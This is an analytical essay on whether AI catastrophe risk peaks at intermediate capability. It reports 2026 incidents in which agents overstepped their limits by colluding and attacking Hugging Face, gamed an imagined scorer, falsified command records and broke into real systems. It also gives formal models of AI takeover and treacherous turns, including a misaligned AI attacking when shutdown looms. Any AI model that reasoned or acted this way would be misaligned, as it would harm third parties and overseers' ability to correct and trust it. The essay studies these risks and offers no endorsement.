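The judgement of AI systems will probably improve gradually, while people trust them with more and more tasks in which a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose, with invented figures, that one generation of AI handles 10 such tasks a year and badly misjudges one in 1,000, which gives 0.01 expected disasters a year. A more capable second generation handles 1,000 tasks a year and misjudges one in 10,000, which gives 0.1. A superintelligent third generation handles 10,000 and misjudges one in a million, which gives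 0.01, so the danger peaks with the second generation. But if the third generation misjudged one task in 50,000, the figure would be 0.2 and there would be no peak. The argument therefore holds only if judgement eventually improves faster than the number of dangerous tasks grows.

### Whether power comes before judgement

People who expect power to come before judgement usually argue that destroying takes less skill than building. An electricity grid, for example, works only while thousands of parts are in the right state, and can fail if a few are not. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) includes a similar idea when outlining the case that AI threatens human survival: superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly because highly destructive ideas are "available to minds only mildly beyond our own". She gives no evidence that such ideas exist, and she later criticises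 the argument that includes this step.

Uneven abilities make it more plausible that an AI would gain the power to cause disaster before the judgement to avoid it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI without general human intelligence could still be superhuman at finding weaknesses in computers or writing fraudulent emails, and could affect a vast number of machines.

Wrecking a civilisation, however, is much harder than breaking one of its parts. People repair grids, isolate the sick and fight back. Anyone planning to kill most of humanity would have to predict and defeat those responses, and a mind that can do this can presumably also see that its plan ends in catastrophe. So perhaps no system will gain the power to cause such a catastrophe without also being able to foresee it.

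This objection applies to catastrophes that somebody plans. An unplanned one requires only enough skill to start something that spreads or that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a small case. The model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to win a hacking exercise that it took for a simulation, and it uploaded a malicious software package to a real public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One of them belonged to a security company, and the package sent back credentials that the model used to get further into the company's systems. The attack took persistence and some skill, but the model did not know the company existed.

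The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, so the case also shows how far this kind of accident is from a global disaster. To do much more damage, a mistake would have to involve something that copies itself, such as a virus, or something already very dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a large autonomous army that attacks people because of an error in a command.

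The AI's judgement is also rarely the only safeguard. Turchin and Denkenberger note that real accidents, including the one at Chernobyl, usually combine failures at several levels, from weak regulation and short-sighted managers to errors by programmers and operators. A system between the two thresholds would cause a catastrophe only if the people around it failed to stop it. They are more likely to fail in the intermediate range than today, because they would be supervising work that the AI does better than any of them could.

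### Random mistakes and wrong goals

An AI can fail consistently, by pursuing something its makers did not intend, or incoherently, by acting differently from one occasion to the next with no goal that explains its actions. Incoherent failure is closer to what the two-threshold argument describes, although a system can also misjudge a situation in the same way every time.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure grows as AI becomes more capable. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error (the square of the bias plus the variance) that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always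 makes the same mistake, and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A model that answers yes 10% of the time has an average answer of 0.1. Its squared bias is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.1. A model that answers yes 60% of the time has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula for comparing probabilities, but a version based on squared error gave similar results.

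The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. They also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

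Errors became more incoherent on all of these tasks as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning and compared the two groups. The answers with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

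The results for size are more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, but a system acting in the world often cannot do this because it cannot undo its first attempt and try again.

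Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the two-threshold argument describes the main danger from more capable AI, at least on tasks near the limit of the AI's ability.

However, their measure is the share of error that is random, not how harmful the error is. In the yes-or-no example, error-incoherence always equals the proportion of right answers. A model that improves from 10% right to 60% right therefore becomes six times as incoherent, even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. This effect can't explain the difference between long and short answers, which were about equally accurate, but it might explain part of the trend on the hardest questions, where the larger models were also more accurate.

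The same example gives some support to the idea that a middle range of ability is dangerous. On any one task, the model's behaviour is most erratic when it is right half the time. The variance is then 0.25, compared with 0.09 when it is right 10% of the time and about 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time. But people give a model harder tasks once it has mastered the easy ones, so the total amount of erratic behaviour may not fall as the model improves.

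Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of their study. Their main tasks all had a clear right answer, and they believe the models' training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they fear that more capable models will make fewer random errors and fail mainly by pursuing what the training rewarded.

Incoherence can also protect people, because an erratic system is bad at carrying out a long plan. Grace describes "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to achieve it. An AI that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and plan strategy but never consider manipulating everyone's brains. She doubts that such systems would necessarily become more coherent by changing themselves. Suppose one prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally,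 and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

### The unauthorised actions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had begun to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records.

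Many of these agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's makers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they thought an automatic scorer would check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it. But OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in their answers.

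The attack was therefore a mistake even by the agents' own standards, and a wiser system with the same goal would have left Hugging Face alone. In that respect, the attack fits the two-threshold argument. But the agents also had the wrong goal. They wanted a passing score whether or not they had done the task, and a wiser agent with that goal would still have cheated.

The agents also understood what people wanted. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in a sample of transcripts that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined it. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it considered this manipulation of a real person. In the few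 cases where an agent considered alerting a human, it did not.

Such a high rate of participation is a consistent failure, which Hägele and colleagues call bias. It counts against their expectation that capable systems will rarely pursue a wrong goal steadily, although it fits their warning about badly designed rewards. The agents cooperated for days, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn. Many of their experiments failed, sometimes ending an agent's run, but the experiments served a common aim.

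OpenAI's set-up was also at fault, because it gave agents impossible tasks and left them able to find one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 95% of the agents ran on that model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

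Their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their account of the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they could not question the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

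Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks where models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. The result supports the view that rewarding cheating can create a lasting wrong goal. However, it comes from simulations run by a company with an interest in showing that its own training is better, and Anthropic itself says that cheating is not the sole cause of such incidents.

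Honest mistakes played a larger part in Anthropic's own incidents. After learning of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left them connected.

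The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, noted early on that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the situation was staged.

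The newest model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three unmatched cases. If the pattern held up in controlled tests, it would be direct evidence that judgement catches up with power, as the later half of the two-threshold argument claims.

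In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software through which a model acts). By the end of August it also blamed the models for motivated reasoning and recklessness. The change seems justified, because false information from Anthropic explains why the models began attacking real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that they were real. Motivated reasoning is a failure of judgement. Recklessness is harder to classify, since a model may take a dangerous action because it underestimates the danger or because it cares too little about it.

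A third set of cases can't be blamed on an accidentally open internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity testing, spread over 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in these tests, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. About 92% of the runs had no such action, so the failures were much less uniform than the attacks on Hugging Face. The model's judgement may have been erratic, or only some of the tasks may have led it to overstep.

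In all of these tests, the models lacked some of the safeguards that companies put on public versions, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The results are therefore better evidence of what models will do when nothing blocks them than of how often they misbehave in ordinary use. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants the companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

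None of the incidents came close to catastrophe. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a possible worse one, in which a swarm of agents attacks banks, hospitals, utilities or cloud networks faster than any human hackers could. The clearest case of power without judgement would be a swarm that did this to get a better test score, without foreseeing that people would die.

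### Whether more competence would have helped

If the agents of 2026 had been more competent, people might never have caught them. The Hugging Face agents were already learning to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made a command appear to have done something it had not. The examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and very rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. A more capable group that set out to deceive people could have used similar methods to avoid being caught.

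Even clumsy conduct can go unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it discovered them only in July, when it went looking. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had detected the intrusion.

A defender of the two-threshold argument can reply that this objection assumes the system becomes more competent but behaves the same way, when better judgement is supposed to change its behaviour. If a system causes harm because it misunderstands its situation, improving its understanding removes both the harm and any reason to hide it. For example, the research model that stopped when it recognised that its target was real had no further attack to conceal.

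The reply is much weaker for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they knew they were doing something unwanted. With better judgement and the same goal, they would have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would have seen perfect scores and might have learned nothing about the agents' willingness to cheat. The agents would have done less damage in July, but OpenAI would have had less reason to correct the goal, or to pause some of its work as it later did, before building more powerful models.

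## Why a system unsure of winning might still attack

A misaligned system with good judgement would know that it might lose a fight with people. It might still attack if it expected to do worse by behaving well.

Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) gives a reason to expect restraint instead. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal will try to survive and gather resources, because both help it reach that goal. Shulman replied that these drives are less threatening in an AI of intermediate power, which could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity, than in an overwhelmingly powerful one. The weaker AI is less likely to win an attack and so has less reason to launch one. But this argument depends on how much the AI can expect from cooperating, which may be very little.

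### The value of cooperating

Kaj Sotala (2024) restates Shulman's rule as an inequality in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of a book chapter on routes to an AI catastrophe. The AI multiplies the values of success and failure by their probabilities and attacks if the sum exceeds the value of continued cooperation. If winning is worth 1 to the AI and failing is worth 0, it attacks when its chance of winning, *p*, is greater than the value of cooperation, *v*.

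Suppose *v* is 0.3, because people let the system pursue some of what it wants. If *p* is 0.1, an attack is worth only a third as much as cooperation, so the system cooperates. Then it learns that its owners intend to shut it down or replace it, and *v* falls to 0.05. An attack is now worth twice as much as cooperation, so the system attacks despite a 90% chance of failure, even though its strength and goals haven't changed.

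*v* can depend strongly on the risk of shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward at every step for as long as it runs. People have a constant chance of shutting it down at each step unless it seizes control. Suppose the reward is one unit and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the one before. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units in total, while seizing control is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight.

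Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, so this AI attacks unless fighting reduces the value of the takeover by more than about 49 units. If the takeover might fail and fighting doesn't reduce its value, the AI needs a slightly better than even chance of winning, because 50 divided by 99 is about 0.51. Raising the risk of shutdown to 10% per step cuts the value of cooperation to about 9 units. The AI will then attack even if its chance of winning is only about one in eleven.

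The AI's patience matters too. If it values each step's reward at 90% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, it won't attack even if it is certain to win. Cooperation is worth about 9.2 units to it, while control is worth 9 because it earns nothing during the takeover step.

Winning may also be worth much less than 1 to a system that still needs people. Sotala points out that an AI that depends on the human economy for electricity and other resources endangers itself by wrecking that economy. An indiscriminate weapon such as a pandemic would threaten everybody, including the people who run the power stations. If the damage reduces the value of winning to 0.4, and *v* is 0.3, the system needs a 75% chance of winning before it will attack. An AI that could quickly build something better than the existing infrastructure would not have this reason to hold back, so the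 restraint is strongest at lower levels of ability.

On the other hand, failing may be worth more than 0. A system might expect to escape and hide, or have human allies who would protect it from retaliation. If failure is worth 0.2, the same system, with *v* at 0.3 and success meaning full victory, will attack if its chance of winning is better than one in eight.

The system also acts on the odds it believes it has. A system with a true 10% chance of winning that believes it has a 40% chance will attack even when *v* is 0.3, and it will usually lose. Sotala accepts that irrationality could equally make a system too timid to attack, but concludes that people can't rely on an AI to refrain just because attacking would be irrational.

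### Waiting for better odds

A misaligned system can also cooperate while it is weak, because people would stop a rebellion, and attack once it is strong enough to win. Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the usual version, the system waits for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition.

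On Bostrom's view, AI systems would behave well at low levels of ability. This would be weak evidence that they were aligned, since a patient misaligned system would behave well too. A dangerous system could also pass through the whole intermediate range without doing anything alarming, and the danger would then come at a higher level.

However, waiting helps only if the system survives and grows stronger, so its value is roughly the chance of surviving until later multiplied by the chance of winning then. The system with a 10% chance of winning now and *v* at 0.3 might have a 50% chance of surviving until its odds reach 80%. Waiting is then worth 0.4, more than attacking at once (0.1) or cooperating permanently (0.3). If its owners plan to replace it, its chance of surviving that long may be only 10%. Waiting is then worth 0.08 and permanent cooperation 0.05, so it attacks at once.

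Saklakov argues that if an attack is worth making at all, the system should make it now, because delay only adds to the risk of shutdown. That is correct if the chance of winning stays the same, as it does in Saklakov's model, but a system whose chance is rising has a reason to delay. It is less clear whether today's kind of AI has that reason. Companies usually get a more capable system by training a new model, and a model that can't expect the new one to share its goals would gain little by waiting.

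Competition can also lead a system to attack early. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either of them prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose one has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 70% chance that its rival will have won by then. Waiting gives it only an 18% chance overall (0.3 × 0.6), so it does better to attack today, although it will probably fail.

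A temporary opening could have the same effect. If a flaw in a company's security gives a system a 35% chance of winning this week, and the company will fix the flaw next week, a system whose *v* is 0.3 and that has no prospect of growing stronger should attack now.

An early attempt might have a smaller aim than ruling the world. Sotala suggests that an AI might only want enough independence to defend itself against takeovers by more powerful AIs. The chapter adds that an AI might threaten limited damage to gain resources if it thought nobody could trace it, or if it controlled an organisation that people could not attack without enormous harm to bystanders. It might also take the risk if stronger AIs were already causing trouble and it thought itself too minor to be worth pursuing.

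The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a similar position on a small scale. Many had impossible tasks. They wanted a passing score, and obeying seemed to offer almost no chance of one, so even a doubtful plan looked better. But nothing in Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that they were fighting for survival, so the attack supports only the general point that a system with little to gain from obeying may try a plan that could easily fail.

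### Catastrophe without a decisive advantage

Sotala argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to win, although most writing about AI takeover focuses on when a system could win. He says an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths could let it cause a catastrophe, meaning serious harm worldwide and ten million or more deaths. An AI with this advantage could still lose every war it started. His extreme case is an AI that destroys humanity and itself in the same attack. It never dominates the world, so it had no decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition.

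An AI could also gain a major advantage while far from superintelligent. Sotala thinks that superhuman skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people might be enough, even if the AI is mediocre at everything else. How much skill it needs depends on the world's defences. He adds that people of ordinary intelligence can do enormous damage, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

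Preventing a takeover may therefore not be adequate protection. Sotala observes that some defences might prevent an AI from gaining a decisive advantage but not a major one. Strong armies and many competing AIs, for instance, might make it impossible for any one system to take over the world, but they would do less to stop a system from killing millions of people before it lost.

One of his scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", combines a major advantage with poor odds. Many groups build misaligned AIs that are not yet enormously capable. Each AI reasons that another may be stronger and that its own small chance of success will shrink if it waits. They rebel one after another, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

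The scenario requires that many of the AIs be misaligned, care about outcomes far enough ahead to bother with a takeover, and have access to something that can kill on a huge scale. They must also be unable to strike a better bargain with people or with each other. Sotala offers the scenario as one possibility among several and does not estimate its probability.

### Why the middle could be the most violent stage

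If an AI attacks whenever *p* exceeds *v*, better odds always make an attack more attractive, so an AI in the intermediate range is no more inclined to attack than a stronger one. That range could still be especially dangerous because an attack there is likely to meet serious resistance and may fail.

Suppose many misaligned systems have values of *v* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and none of them can wait. At any given chance of winning, the systems whose *v* is below that chance attack and the rest cooperate.

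| Chance of winning | Systems that attack | Attack and fail | Attack and win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 81% |

Failed attacks are most common here when the system has even odds of winning, so this danger peaks in the middle range of capability. Loss of control through a successful takeover keeps becoming more common as the odds improve. The expected number of deaths also keeps rising if a failed attack kills a hundred million people and a takeover kills everyone.

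If every system expects to be replaced and has a *v* of 0.05, all of them attack when their chance of winning is 10%, and 90% of them fail. The threat of replacement therefore moves the peak in failed attacks to the bottom of the range, where systems can barely threaten anybody. These weaker systems would probably do less damage, but one with a single dangerous skill might do a great deal.

Even a successful attack may be more destructive at this stage than a later one. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI, slightly above human level and still improving itself, would have too little time to find an elegant route to power and would probably choose a simpler and more brutal one. For example, it might provoke a war between nuclear powers, whereas an AI with advanced nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone. They think the more advanced AI might still destroy humanity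 later for resources.

They describe several ways such an AI might use a disaster as cover or as a threat. While its makers still confine it, it could stage a crisis, or falsely predict one, so that they release it to help. After escaping, it might cause a catastrophe to stop other teams from finishing their own AIs. It might also build a doomsday weapon and demand control of the world in exchange for not using it. Citing Shulman, they add that even a benevolent AI could use this kind of blackmail if it thought the good it could do after winning outweighed the risk of extinction.

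Turchin and Denkenberger claim that a paperclip maximizer and a truly benevolent AI would behave almost identically at first, because both would be struggling to survive. This seems too strong. A benevolent AI can hope that its makers will approve of its goals once they understand them, so it can expect more from cooperation than a paperclip maximizer can. The claim is more convincing if the makers can't tell the two apart and would shut down both.

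Their scenarios also leave out what the AI depends on. A young AI that starts a nuclear war may destroy the power supplies and chip factories it needs to grow. An AI with good judgement would notice this, so a faked crisis is more plausible than a real one unless the AI already has machines that can replace human workers.

### Raising the value of cooperation

If a low *v* makes attacks more likely, people could try to raise it. Shulman proposed building AIs whose wants people could satisfy with few resources, in case robustly safe AI proved infeasible. He also proposed credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

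In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a legal proposal of this kind. It concerns AIs that are at least somewhat misaligned, can think strategically and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Under current law, such an AI is its company's property. The company has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has an equally good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but deceiving testers does not show that a model would risk a war.

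They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to both attacking. In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An AI that expects people to be peaceful gains by attacking, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If it expects them to attack, it still gains by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. People face the same payoffs, so the same reasoning applies to them.

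As Salib and Goldstein point out, threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. They also reject giving AIs only a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. People could not credibly promise to respect this right as AIs became more capable. Even if everyone believed the promise, it would bring peace only in some versions of the dilemma, since the right makes the AI better off only by making people correspondingly worse off.

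They recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A peace treaty would be useless as a contract, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But contracts for small exchanges could be useful. For example, people might offer an AI computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side would value what it receives more than what it gives up, and the prospect of billions more exchanges would give both a reason to keep the peace.

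If future trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each side in the example, peace is worth 8, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but doesn't give them a reason to expect it. Salib and Goldstein observe that countries whose economies depend on each other may be less likely to go to war. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, which suggests that trade can fail to prevent war when each side fears the other's next move.

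Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage even after AIs surpass them at every valuable task. Suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one unit of research or one repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does. It therefore gains by trading the person anything less than that for a repair, even though it is ten times faster at repairs.

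This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it can easily run another copy of itself to do the repairs, it has much less reason to hire anyone. Trade must also be worth more to it than seizing everything people own, including the land and energy they use. As an AI's chance of winning nears certainty, *v* must approach 1 to keep it peaceful, and ordinary commerce is unlikely to be worth that much. Bargaining should therefore work better in the intermediate range than above it, which supports Shulman's view that this range has safer possibilities.

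The payments could also strengthen the AI. Suppose a contract raises *v* from 0.05 to 0.3, but the AI uses the computing power it earns to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 40%. It had reason to attack before the contract and still does afterwards, but now it is much more likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights they propose would not prevent every conflict. They see these rights as a precondition for also giving AIs legal duties, which makes sense because a court could penalize an AI that owns property by taking it away.

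### Deals with early schemers

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes striking deals with AI systems, a narrower step than giving them general legal rights. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. The essay imagines a company in March 2028 that has fully automated software engineering. Its safety team is preparing for a more powerful model and has no idea whether the current one is plotting against the company.

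One proposal is to pay misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, a short announcement of the essay he wrote with Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi, explains why such a deal might appeal to both sides. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. An early schemer, which conspires against people but has no reasonable chance of taking over, may have no better option. People would get help against more dangerous AIs they build later.

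How much people would have to offer an AI not to attack depends on what it wants. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Making deals with early schemers* argues that some AIs may value each additional resource less and less, even on the scale of the universe, and that people could satisfy such an AI with a tiny fraction of future wealth. These AIs resemble the easily satisfied systems that Shulman wanted people to build. Other AIs may value every additional star equally. An AI of this kind with a 10% chance of winning everything will want more than 10% of everything, even if it completely trusts people to keep the deal.

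The AI probably won't completely trust people to keep their word. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, and a 10% chance that it would win if it attacked. To an AI that values every star equally, an offer of a fifth of all future resources is then worth only as much as a certain 6% of them, so it will prefer to attack. An AI that would be fully satisfied with a tiny payment has a 30% chance of getting all it wants from the same offer, so it accepts. Lack of trust therefore does the most damage with an AI that wants everything, which is the kind people most need a deal with.

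The AI has good reason to doubt the offer, because it would have to expose itself before receiving payment, and its owners could then switch it off without losing anything. It may also suspect that the offer is only a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a real software registry for part of a simulation, and a model might just as easily mistake a sincere offer for a trick. The same commenter suggests letting the AI consider the deal somewhere demonstrably private, since it may be afraid even to think about confessing where someone might see those thoughts.

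*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For instance, an AI could receive computing time this week in exchange for pointing out a security flaw. Such deals remove most of the need to trust a distant promise, but they also limit how much the AI can be offered. People may also hesitate to give a known schemer anything useful while it is still dangerous.

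People can't fully trust the AI either. It might reveal one hidden plan and keep another, or an AI with no hidden plan might make up a confession to earn the reward. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Making deals with early schemers* warns that an AI's admission of misalignment won't convince sceptics, and suggests paying something for a confession and more for compelling evidence. The commenter also thinks researchers could treat an AI's acceptance of a deal as a sign of scheming and use it to study the problem. That would partly undermine the deals, because an AI that expects researchers to use its acceptance against it will be less willing to accept.

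### Whether a failed attack would be a useful warning

A failed attack gives people information that a treacherous turn would have hidden. They learn that at least one system was misaligned and which weaknesses it exploited, and they may take warnings about stronger systems more seriously. A small failed attack could be among the best things to happen in the intermediate range. OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face attack, although it was not an attempt to seize power and people still argued about what it meant.

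A large attack could leave people less able to act on what they learned from it. Sotala warns of "global turbulence", in which institutions are under strain and cooperation and long-term planning become harder. Another AI project might then go out of control and do even more damage. After ten million deaths, governments might stop building such systems, or each might decide that it needs a stronger AI than its enemies have.

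The response to an attack could also provoke other misaligned systems, because people would be quicker to shut down anything suspicious. In the version of Saklakov's model described above, raising the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step cuts the chance of success an AI needs to justify attacking from about 51% to 9%. Some systems that had been willing to cooperate would then have reason to attack. Saklakov also argues that peace can't be stable if the AI loses nothing by trying to take over, because people who recognise this will strike first. People are more likely to recognise this after an attack has warned them.

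Whether the warning helps therefore depends partly on how quickly people can find and shut down the other misaligned systems. Doing so before those systems act removes the danger. But if the search takes months and the systems learn of it on the first day, the announcement may do more harm than the original attack. Offering a credible deal at the same time could help by giving a system that fears discovery a better option than a desperate attack.

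Failed attacks also give developers a biased sample of misaligned systems, because a system that is impatient, overconfident or about to lose its chance is more likely to attack early than one with good reason to wait. If developers retrain or discard every system that attacks early, but change nothing else about how they build systems, the misaligned ones that remain may be the patient ones.

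## Attacks and weapons that such AI puts in human hands

An AI that never attacked anyone on its own initiative could still contribute to a catastrophe by obeying a person who wanted one, because it would give that person skills better than those of the best human experts. Offering the AI a better deal would not prevent this, since the motive is the person's. Its makers could train it to refuse such requests, but some users would get around the training or use a model without it.

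Grace raised the possibility that destructive ideas are available to "minds only mildly beyond our own", and this applies equally to obedient AI. If a moderately superhuman system can find a cheap way to kill millions of people, so can anyone who gets it to answer the question. The danger of misuse might then be greatest in the intermediate range, because AI would have made the weapon cheap before any institution or AI system was strong enough to stop everyone who might use it.

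The danger of misuse could begin before AI reaches the intermediate range and continue after it. Turchin and Denkenberger's table of risks places the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology at the level of today's narrow AI. It also lists an "evil AI", which serves malevolent people, among the dangers that follow an AI's takeover of the world. The danger of misuse would peak in the intermediate range only if AI made attacking easier at first and defending easier later.

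### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once people have invented a technology, they can't un-invent it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world in which anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

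Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. A few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

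A weapon that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. In that case, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people can make the weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 if only 10,000 specialists can make the weapon and they are no more or less violent than everyone else. It rises to 100 if AI lets 100 million people make it.

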